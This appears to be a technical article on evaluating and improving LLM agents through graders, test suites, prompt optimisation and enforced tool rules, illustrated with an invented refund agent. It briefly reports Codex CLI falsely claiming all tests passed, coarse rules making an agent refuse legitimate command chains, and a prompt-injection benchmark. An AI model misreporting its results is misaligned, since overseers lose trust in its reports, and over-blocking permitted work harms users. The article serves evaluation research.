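Errors in code checks can distort scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic found that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After those problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

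Anthropic recommends using a separate model judge for each quality and letting it answer "unknown". Song counts an inconclusive verdict as a failure if the rule concerns safety, and leaves it out of the score if the rule concerns quality. To check human verdicts, Song has at least two experts label the same sample independently. If they keep disagreeing, the rule is probably unclear.

Even a fairly good judge gives a biased pass rate, but developers can correct it if they know how often the judge is wrong. Two rates describe its errors:

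- The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of runs that really succeeded which the judge passes.
- The true negative rate, or TNR, is the share of runs that really failed which the judge fails.

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate and $p$ the pass rate that the judge reports. The judge passes a share TPR of the real successes and, by mistake, a share $1 - \text{TNR}$ of the real failures:

$$
p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{TNR})(1-\theta)
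$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$
\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}
$$

If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 and passes 75% of the runs, the true pass rate is (0.75 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.7, or about 79%. The measured rate is too low because most runs succeed, so the judge fails more good runs than it passes bad ones. For a weak agent, the measured rate is too high. With the same judge, an agent that succeeds half the time would have a measured pass rate of 55%.

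The formula comes from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Developers estimate the two rates by having people label some of the runs that the judge has graded. These estimates add uncertainty, which the paper includes in a formula for the combined margin of error. If the shop had 100 judged runs and human labels for 100 other successes and 100 other failures, the 79% would have a margin of about 14 points either way. Judging more runs would narrow the margin without more human labels, but only up to a point, because the uncertainty from the existing labels would remain.

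The correction also requires a reasonably good judge. If a judge guesses at random, its TPR and TNR sum to 1, so the denominator is zero and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator shrinks, and cites earlier work in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

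Fiedler also warns against measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct another model's scores. On a set of biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using a shared correction on these questions led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

The same could happen with two versions of an agent. Suppose a new prompt makes the refund agent more polite but no more accurate, and the judge is more likely to pass a wrong run if the agent is polite. The judge's TNR falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so it now passes 79% of runs instead of 75%. If the shop corrects this score with the old TNR, it gets 85%, an apparent gain of six points for an agent that makes as many mistakes as before. The shop should therefore label some runs from each version.

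### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can pass a test on one try and fail it on the next. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, two measures describe its results over $k$ tries:

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k
$$

The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of tries has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only about a 32% chance of succeeding all four times.

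A developer who can ask a coding agent for four fixes and keep the one that works may care most about pass@k. For customer support, pass^k is usually more relevant, because each customer expects the first conversation to go well. It also matters when customers try to get around the rules. If the refund agent correctly declines an expired order 75% of the time, a customer who opens four separate chats has a 68% chance of getting a refund.

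Developers can't work out pass^k from a suite's average pass rate. If the average is 75%, the agent might pass each task 75% of the time, which gives a pass^4 of 32%. Or it might always pass three-quarters of the tasks and always fail the rest, which gives a pass^4 of 75%. Developers have to run each task several times to find out which is closer to the truth.

Song proposes a separate requirement for each kind of situation, with a pass^k rate of 100% for safety rules and at least 95% for ordinary quality. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing five tries in a row.

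### The refund suite

The invented shop builds its suite from all 120 failures and a random 280 of the 880 successes. Anthropic suggests starting with only 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, since early changes tend to have large effects. But the refund agent already succeeds 88% of the time, so the shop needs more tasks to detect the smaller gains that remain.

The shop divides the 400 tasks into three sets, each with the same mix of old failures and old successes.

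| Set | Old failures | Old successes | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 30 | 70 | 100 | The proposer reads these traces and writes changes |
| Validation | 60 | 140 | 200 | The acceptance test uses the scores to keep or reject a change |
| Test | 30 | 70 | 100 | The shop runs these once, for the final measurement |

The validation set holds tasks that the proposer has not read. The shop also needs a separate test set because it will try many changes on the validation set, and some will do well there by luck. Very similar conversations should go in the same set. If 15 customers asked about the same faulty kettle and their conversations were split between the development and validation sets, a rule about that kettle would raise the validation score too.

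The test set isn't completely fresh, because the shop's staff read all 120 failures when they counted the causes. They can still hide the test traces from the proposer, and they could build a cleaner test set from next month's conversations. If someone has to open a protected task to find a bug, Song would move that task to the ordinary regression tests and replace it.

The current agent passes 300 of the 400 tasks, or 75%, on its first run, although it succeeds in 88% of live conversations. Its score is lower on the suite because old failures make up 30% of the tasks but only 12% of live conversations. If every conversation went as before, the agent would pass only the 280 old successes, or 70%. It also passes 26 of the old failures, many of which were chance slips, and fails six of the old successes, again by chance. Developers can't use the old failures that the agent now passes to test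 whether a fix works, but they can still use them to catch regressions.

To estimate the live rate, the shop can weight the two groups by their share of real conversations:

$$
0.88 \times \frac{274}{280} + 0.12 \times \frac{26}{120} \approx 0.89
$$

The result is close to the 88% in the logs. The weights also affect which changes are worth making. Each old failure in the suite represents one logged conversation, and each old success about three (880 / 280). If a change fixes six old failures and breaks three old successes, the suite score rises by three tasks, but the shop should expect about three more failures per 1,000 live conversations. It should therefore report the two groups separately. A later section covers how to tell such differences from chance.

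### How suites go wrong

Expert review doesn't guarantee good tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500 to create SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138.

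In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

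The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Broken tests are one reason a model might fail, so this group may contain more of them than the rest of the benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362. If no honest solution could pass those 82, a model could honestly score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. At that level, a gain of a few points could come from guessing what the tests require. The flaws matter less when developers compare two harnesses on the same tasks with the same model, as Chen and colleagues did with HarnessFix, because the same bad tests apply to both.

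A model may also have seen the answers in training, because the benchmark's problems and fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks, and each reproduced the original fix for at least one task. Gemini did so from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too.

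The invented shop's conversations are private, so its model probably wasn't trained on them, but test answers can still leak through the harness. A proposer might copy an order number and its correct refund into the prompt as an example. The shop can catch this by searching each proposed change for names and order numbers from the test suite. The agent might also save a note about a customer during one test and read it during another, which the shop can prevent by resetting the agent's memory before each run.

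Tests also become outdated. If the shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, every test with a 20-day-old order would reward the wrong behaviour. Crowder recommends keeping each failure in the suite permanently, so that old problems cannot return unnoticed. Song's rule is more practical because developers may update or retire obsolete tests after a review, though never just to make a failing version pass. When the tests change, the shop has to rerun both the old and new agents, since scores from different versions of a suite are not comparable.

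A suite can become less useful even if the rules stay the same. Once the agent passes nearly everything, the suite can still detect regressions but can no longer show improvement. Customers also start asking about things that neither the tests nor the existing graders cover. *AI is eating the AI engineering loop* (Verheyden, 2026) therefore recommends that people keep reading a regular sample of traces even after they automate most of the loop. In the shop, the first customers to pay with gift cards would appear in such a sample before anyone had thought to test for them.

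## Tuning prompts, notes and tool rules

Once the invented shop's developers have a test suite, they can start changing the agent. The easiest parts to change are its instructions, its notes from earlier runs, and its tool policy. The model may ignore instructions and notes, but code can enforce most of a tool policy.

### Searching for better instructions

Researchers have been automating prompt writing for several years. In Reflexion, an early method, an agent comments on its failed attempt and reads the comment before trying again. DSPy, a programming framework from 2023, treats prompts as settings that a program can search over. In TextGrad, a model criticises the system's output, and the criticism guides the next edit to the prompt, much as a gradient guides changes to weights in training. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) points out that lessons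 of this kind are often written for a single interaction and then lost.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written feedback with an evolutionary search, which keeps many versions of a prompt and builds new ones from them. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a grader and a limit on the number of rollouts. It splits the tasks into a development set and a validation set, then repeats these steps:

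1. Choose one of the prompts kept so far.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a few development tasks. Collect the traces, the scores and any text from the grader, such as an error message.
3. Show all of this to a model and ask it to work out what in the prompt helped or hurt, and to write a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks, and discard it if the average score does not rise.
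5. If the score rises, keep the new version and run it on every validation task.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system has several prompts, GEPA edits them in turn, one per round.

The choice in step 1 matters a good deal. A search that always builds on the best prompt so far tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead considers every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task. It then drops any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose the invented shop has three prompts and four validation tasks:

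| Prompt | Expired order 1 | Expired order 2 | Recent order | Order in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| With a rule about dates | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| With a rule about currencies | fail | fail | pass | pass |

GEPA drops the original prompt because the date prompt dominates it. The date prompt has the best score (sometimes tied) on three tasks and the currency prompt on two, so GEPA builds on them with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. A search that always built on the prompt with the highest average score would ignore the currency prompt. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues found that such a search raised the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

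GEPA can also combine prompts from different versions of an agent. If the refund agent used one prompt to decide on refunds and another to write replies, a merge could take the decision prompt from one version and the reply prompt from another. Merging raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B.

The main comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

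| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
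| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average was about six points higher than GRPO's, although nearly all of the lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. Both tasks use a chain of prompts to search for documents, and the starting prompts contained almost no instructions on how to search. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, perhaps because a model that can't solve a hard problem gains less from better instructions.

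Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt on IFBench. The full search there took 3,593 rollouts, about 15% of GRPO's total. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts on the validation set. For the invented shop, with 200 validation tasks, a budget of 4,000 rollouts would cover fewer than 20 accepted prompts.

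GEPA also did better than other prompt optimisers, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 12.2 points, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2 (from the DSPy project). No agent changed records or spent money in these six tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how well GEPA would work on a refund agent.

### Notes that accumulate

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time, so a new version can lose a useful detail from the old one. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), known as ACE, keeps lessons as separate items in a list and can add or edit them individually. The agent attempts tasks, a model analyzes the results, and a curator updates the list. ACE also counts how often each item has helped or harmed, and removes duplicates. For the refund agent, one item might be "For orders priced in euros, send the payment tool the code EUR", which the developers could delete without changing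 the rest of the list if it caused trouble.

Some of the published figures on ACE come from researchers proposing alternatives. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also improves the procedure for writing notes, and reports that it reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts and 13.6 times faster training. However, training accuracy is measured on the tasks used to produce the notes, not on new ones.

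Lists of instructions tend to grow, even when people maintain them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public software projects. The instructions came from files such as CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of each session. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. After such a rewrite, the files grew faster than before.

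Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. Adding one is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it prevents. Testing instructions one at a time doesn't reliably show this, because two of them may prevent the same failure. Removing either one alone then has no effect, so both look useless, but removing both brings the failure back. To rule this out for $n$ instructions, maintainers might have to test all $2^n$ subsets.

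The model behind this explanation is simple. Suppose maintainers add $A$ instructions with each commit (a saved set of changes), and remember the reason for an instruction $a$ commits later with probability $e^{-ba}$. If they delete only instructions whose reasons they remember, the chance of deletion falls so quickly with age that some share $S_\infty$ of instructions is never deleted. After $t$ commits, the expected length of the file is roughly

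$$
\mathbb{E}|D_t| \approx A\,S_\infty\,t
$$

The file therefore grows in a straight line even if the agent's job never changes. Chakrabarti estimates $b$ at 0.222, which means half the reasons are lost after about three commits. The estimate for $S_\infty$ is 74.5%, so about three of every four added instructions would stay until someone rewrote the file. Growth can be slower in practice. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), one team's file went from 5 behaviour rules to 18 in three weeks and stayed at 18 in the fourth, though four weeks is a short period.

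Programmers deal with the same problem by writing comments, notes that explain the code to other programmers and that the computer ignores. Chakrabarti tested comments in prompts by hiding a set of instructions and having models reconstruct them from reports of failures. Some of the models could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it and what happened after it was added. Models that later edited the prompt saw the comments, but the model following the prompt did not. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were about three times as long as the original instructions, while those with comments were only 1.4% longer. Both kinds of prompt met only 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86% for the original instructions.

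Chakrabarti also compared comments with an ACE-style list. On a set of coding conventions, the list ended 30% longer than the original instructions and met 28% of the requirements, while the commented prompt ended 33% shorter and met 36%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ACE, because Chakrabarti made every item binding, whereas ACE's items are advice for the agent to use where relevant.

In a small test on 11 real projects, a model removed 17% of the instructions from agents' instruction files, using comments reconstructed from each file's history. Agents then followed 44.2% of the instructions that applied to their tasks, up from 42.1% with the uncut files. Compliance was only 37.5% with files that the projects' own maintainers had rewritten.

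A long file can also contain rules that conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a rules file containing two instructions that were each sensible but conflicted by accident. One told the agents to add idempotency keys, which are identifiers that stop a repeated request from being paid twice. The other told them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that all tests passed when it had passed fewer than half of the hidden ones.

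Instructions can also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents followed an old instruction file over the code that contradicted it, even when they recognised the conflict. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions corrected this. In the invented shop, if the prompt gives the refund period as 30 days and the shop later changes its policy page to 14, the agent could still follow the prompt. It would be safer to state the period only on the policy page and have the prompt refer to that page.

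Irrelevant text in a prompt can do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for prompt additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail mathematics problems. The search added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the placeholder "final answer" instead of giving a number. An ordinary note is unlikely to do so much damage. But few people would have predicted this effect by reading the prompt, so developers have to test even additions that look harmless.

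Showing the agent fewer notes at a time can limit these problems. *AgentGuard* (2026) condenses 461 failed traces from coding agents into 15 rules, which include exceptions and required evidence, and loads only the rules that fit the current task.

### Changing the tool policy

Developers can also change what the tools accept. The table gives examples for the invented shop.

| Change | Example | What could go wrong |
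|---|---|---|
| Clearer description | Label the amount field "in the currency of the order" | The model may still misread it |
| Argument check | Reject a refund larger than the order | A refund that includes return postage fails |
| Precondition | Require the customer to confirm before the agent pays | The agent may fail to recognise a confirmation |
| Call limit | Allow one refund per order | A customer returning two items separately gets only one refund |
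| Permission | Require a person's approval above $100 | Customers wait for staff |

A clearer description is still only text, but code can enforce the other four changes. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), each check runs before a proposed tool call is executed and can pass the call, block it or return a correction, such as the name of a missing argument. The agent can then retry, up to a set limit. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for rules that depend on earlier calls. In one example, an agent may send a report once, and only to an address that came from the company directory. A similar rule for the refund agent could require the currency to come from the order record instead of from the model.

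Narrower tools can also make written advice more useful. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents given only written guidelines about staying within their task did worse in several categories of misbehaviour than agents without guidelines. The paper's explanation is that the guidelines called for precise edits, but the agents still had only general-purpose tools. Its solution was to combine the guidelines with specialised tools.

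Rules that are too coarse block legitimate work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 refusals over seven weeks on a research project whose rules barred a coding agent from certain files. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands and only one broke a rule, but the system refused the whole chain.

### Written rules and enforced rules

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports that companies selling coding agents describe prompt files as advisory in their guides and recommend hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points, for hard limits. One reason not to rely on written rules is that agents became less likely to follow them as a coding session went on, according to research cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026).

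Many developers write security rules as text. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one. Only about 4–16% of the rules had such a control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, but it has no matching control for "Never put customer secrets in logs" because someone has to judge what counts as a secret.

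These percentages understate what developers could enforce, because Yan excluded controls that require new code. They also don't measure how often agents obeyed the written rules. The shop is in a better position than most of these developers because it owns its refund tool and can add any check to it.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether written rules help. The guardrails in the study are sentences beginning "do not", which nothing enforces. The researchers ran Claude Code on 58 software bugs that it fixed only some of the time. It fixed 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either expert-written rules or rule files chosen at random from public projects. It did better with each of the seven sets of rules than without any, even though one set was intended for a different kind of programming, so the researchers suggest that having any rules makes the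 agent more careful.

A simpler explanation is that the run without rules scored low by chance. All seven comparisons use that same run, so a low score there would make every set of rules look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 bugs, Zhang and colleagues ran the no-rules condition three times and got an average of 60.3%. The seven sets of rules in the first experiment averaged 59.6%. Together, the two experiments provide little evidence that rules of any kind raised the score.

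The evidence comparing "do" and "do not" rules is also weak. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time and reran 35 tasks. The three rules whose removal lowered the score by more than five points all began "do not", and the four whose removal raised it by that much all told the agent to do something. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the score the most, by 20 points, or seven tasks. But when the researchers gave the agent one rule at a time, the ban on new dependencies, one of the three helpful rules, was among the most harmful. Each task was run only once, so chance could easily explain these conflicting results.

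Zhang and colleagues also found no decline in bug fixes with up to 50 rules in the file. This is compatible with Chakrabarti's worry about long prompts, because an agent can fix a bug while ignoring half of its instructions, but a refund agent's job is mostly to follow them.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, offers a closer comparison for customer service. Its system uses a model to translate a written policy into rules that code can check before each tool call. They tested it on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The agent had the written policy in its prompt throughout, so the difference in results measures the effect of enforcing it. The table covers only calls that changed something, such as a booking.

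| Task set | Calls that broke the policy, prompt only | Calls that broke the policy, with enforced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The total number of airline calls fell by two-thirds, but the number that complied with the policy hardly changed, from 119 to 113, so the rules don't seem to have simply stopped the agent from working. In retail, compliant calls rose from 423 to 542. The share of airline calls that broke the policy without enforcement depends on how strictly one reads the requirement for customer confirmation, and on a looser reading it was 36.8%. The agent also ran on a fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B, and a stronger one might break fewer rules without enforcement.

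Translating policies into code introduces errors. Yu and colleagues' checks repaired or rejected 37% of the model's draft rules for the airline and 13% for retail. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a block on every tool, including the two that look the user up, so no conversation could proceed. The checks could not detect rules that worked but misstated the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

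Even correct rules can block useful work. In another benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the rules blocked any payment to an account that the user had not named or paid before. They stopped every payment to the attacker, but also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

### Two fixes for the refund agent

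The hypothetical refund agent most often fails by paying a refund without checking the order date, as it did in 46 of the 120 cases. The developers draft two fixes.

**Fix A** adds a sentence to the prompt: "Before you pay a refund, look up the order and check that its purchase date is within the period in the refund policy."

**Fix B** changes the refund tool so that it refuses to run until the agent has looked up the order:

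```python
def pay_refund(order_id, amount, currency):
    if order_id not in orders_looked_up:
        return "Not paid. Look up this order and check its date first."
    return send_payment(order_id, amount, currency)
```

The lookup tool adds an order to `orders_looked_up` when it returns a real record, and the model can't add one by claiming to have checked. Yu and colleagues likewise accept facts only from tool results and the user, never from the agent's own statements. They also prefer a precondition to a ban where a fact might be missing, because a ban lets the call through if the fact that would trigger it is absent. A precondition blocks the call until the fact arrives.

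Fix A covers the whole check, including the comparison of dates, but nothing forces the agent to perform it. A customer who argues for twenty messages might still get a refund on an expired order. The sentence could also make the agent too strict. If the shop's policy allows late refunds for faulty goods, an agent that focuses on the date might refuse a customer whose kettle broke after 40 days. The sentence may also conflict with another instruction in the prompt, such as one to settle small refunds quickly.

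Fix B ensures that the agent looks up the record, but not that it compares the dates. The agent could fetch the record, ignore the date and pay anyway, so the fix may not prevent failures in which the agent already had the record. The developers could have the tool compare the dates too, but then the tool would need to handle every exception in the policy, or it would always refuse the customer with the broken kettle.

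Fix B could also block refunds that the shop owes. If the lookup tool is down, the agent can't issue any refunds. If a customer has lost the order number and the agent finds the order with a separate search by email address, the refund tool won't count that search as a lookup. An agent that doesn't understand the error message might keep retrying until it runs out of steps, or tell the customer that the refund is impossible.

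The developers can find some of these problems with little effort by replaying the logged conversations, as Yu and colleagues did, and counting the correct refunds that Fix B would have refused. But they can't tell from the logs whether the agent would look up the order and try again after a refusal, so they still have to run the agent on the test suite.

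## Letting a coding agent edit the harness

In the invented shop, the developers wrote both Fix A and Fix B themselves. They could instead give the job to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent can write a sentence for the prompt or a check for the refund tool, and it can read far more traces than a person has time for.

### Failures that need code

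Rewording the prompt can't fix some of the refund agent's failures. If the lookup tool returns the price of an order as "80", with no currency, the model has to guess between pounds and dollars, however firmly the instruction to check is worded. Somebody has to change the tool to return the currency too. The 18 conversations that ended before the payment tool confirmed the refund are similar. The prompt can include an instruction to wait, but the control loop determines when a run ends. A few lines of code can keep the run going until the payment appears in the shop's records.

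Coding agents don't always choose to edit code, though. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent edit the harness of an assistant agent on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. When it could edit freely, 91.5% of its edits changed only text, such as prompt rules, tool descriptions or reminders. Their system, also called AutoSaddler, gives the coding agent a list of nine types of edit and has it edit code before text. With the resulting harness, the assistant completed 62.0% of new tasks, compared with 56.9% with the freely edited harness and 53.0% with the starting one.

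The code edits fixed failing tasks about as often as the text edits (55% against 58%) but broke working ones about half as often (8% against 17%). Timing may explain some of this difference, because the code edits came first, when the harness had more obvious faults.

### What the coding agent reads

A coding agent needs evidence to work from, and Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, tested how much of it to provide. Their system keeps a folder for every harness it has tried, containing the source code, the scores and the full traces. Each round has four steps:

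1. The coding agent (Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6) searches the folders for signs of what went wrong and what helped.
2. It writes one or more new harnesses. It can make a small edit to an earlier version or start again.
3. A program checks that each new harness runs, then tests it on a set of search tasks.
4. The system saves the code, scores and traces in a new folder, and the next round begins.

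A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. Lee and colleagues estimate the corresponding figure for GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, at about 8,000. No model can read 10 million tokens at once, so the coding agent looks through the files with ordinary search commands. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

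To test whether the raw traces helped, Lee and colleagues ran the search with less information. The tasks were text classification, such as predicting a criminal charge from a case description. All three versions of the coding agent saw the earlier harnesses' code and scores.

| What else the coding agent could read | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
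| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With raw traces, even the median harness beat the best one from either of the other searches. The summaries don't seem to have helped, probably because whoever summarises a trace has to decide what matters before knowing what caused the failure. HarnessFix, described earlier, also lost much of its gain when it had only summaries. But a classification harness mostly decides which labelled examples to show the model, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an agent that takes actions.

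In one search, the coding agent used its past attempts to choose its next edits. Two early candidates combined changes to the harness's structure with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. Because the agent could see more than its latest attempt, it could compare the two and find that they shared the new prompt. It then tested the structural changes without that prompt. After that, it switched to a safer edit that only added to the harness, and this became the best candidate of the search.

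The final harnesses did fairly well on new data. On the classification tasks, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on test data, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the list of lessons from the previous section. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input as ACE did. In mathematics, a harness that retrieves solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search for a harness. A standard keyword search accounted for 3.4 of those points.

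The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues searched and measured on the same 89 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4% and Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness they used as a starting point, scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They checked the code for task-specific text and argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in weights. That argument holds for a rule that names a particular task, but not for a time limit that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

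### What a proposer can predict

A coding agent usually explains why its edit should help, and *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks such explanations against the results. Its system, AHE, stores each part of the harness in its own file so that it can undo one edit without disturbing the rest. After each round, one agent reads the traces and writes a report on every task. A second agent, the proposer, then edits the harness. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause of the failure, and the tasks the edit should fix or might break. The next round tests these predictions, and AHE reverses the edits that failed.

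The table gives the average results over nine rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Precision* is the share of the proposer's named tasks that changed as predicted. *Recall* is the share of changed tasks that the proposer had named.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit will fix this task | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
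| The edit may break this task | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The random baselines also let us estimate how many tasks changed, because random guesses are right as often as tasks change. In a typical round, about six of the 89 tasks went from failing to passing and about five went from passing to failing. The proposer named about nine tasks it expected to fix, and three of them were fixed. It also named about five tasks it thought were at risk, but on average only one of these broke every two rounds. Almost nine in ten of the tasks that broke were ones it had not named as at risk.

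The proposer predicted fixes about five times better than guessing, but breakages only twice as well. A likely reason is that it has read the traces of the failures it is trying to fix, whereas an edit can break tasks that the proposer had no reason to think about. Some breakages must have been due to chance, which nobody can predict, but chance affects fixes as well, so it is a less likely explanation for the difference.

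Developers can therefore use a proposer's account to understand what an edit is for, but shouldn't rely on it as a safety check. If a coding agent made the refund tool compare dates, it would probably predict correctly that many of the 46 date failures would disappear. It might not predict that the edit could also block a valid late refund for the customer whose kettle broke after 40 days. The shop has to run all its regression tests, including those the proposer predicts the edit won't affect.

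Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, AHE raised GPT-5.4's score on the same 89 tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then put each part of the final harness into the starting version by itself:

| Part added to the starting harness | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) | 71.9% | +2.2 |
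| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

They conclude that general advice in a prompt transfers poorly and that the gains come from the other parts. But the most useful part, the memory, is also text. It holds 12 lessons about specific situations, while the prompt contains 79 lines of general working rules. The experiment therefore supports specific text over general text more than it supports code over text, though the prompt's loss is only two tasks.

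The separate gains from the three helpful parts total 11.1 points, but the whole harness gained only 7.3. Several parts made the agent check its work before finishing, and together they used up steps on repeated checks.

### Self-Harness

AHE used the same model for the agent and the proposer, but ran the proposer as a separate agent with its own instructions. In Self-Harness, the model writes its proposals while running in the harness it is improving. Zhang and colleagues argue that this approach suits a model's particular weaknesses and avoids needing a stronger model to do the editing.

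Each round begins with a run of the current harness on the development tasks. The system gives every failure a signature with three parts:

- the reason the grader rejected the run, such as a missing file;
- how the agent's behaviour contributed to that result;
- the general pattern behind the behaviour, such as repeating a command that has already failed.

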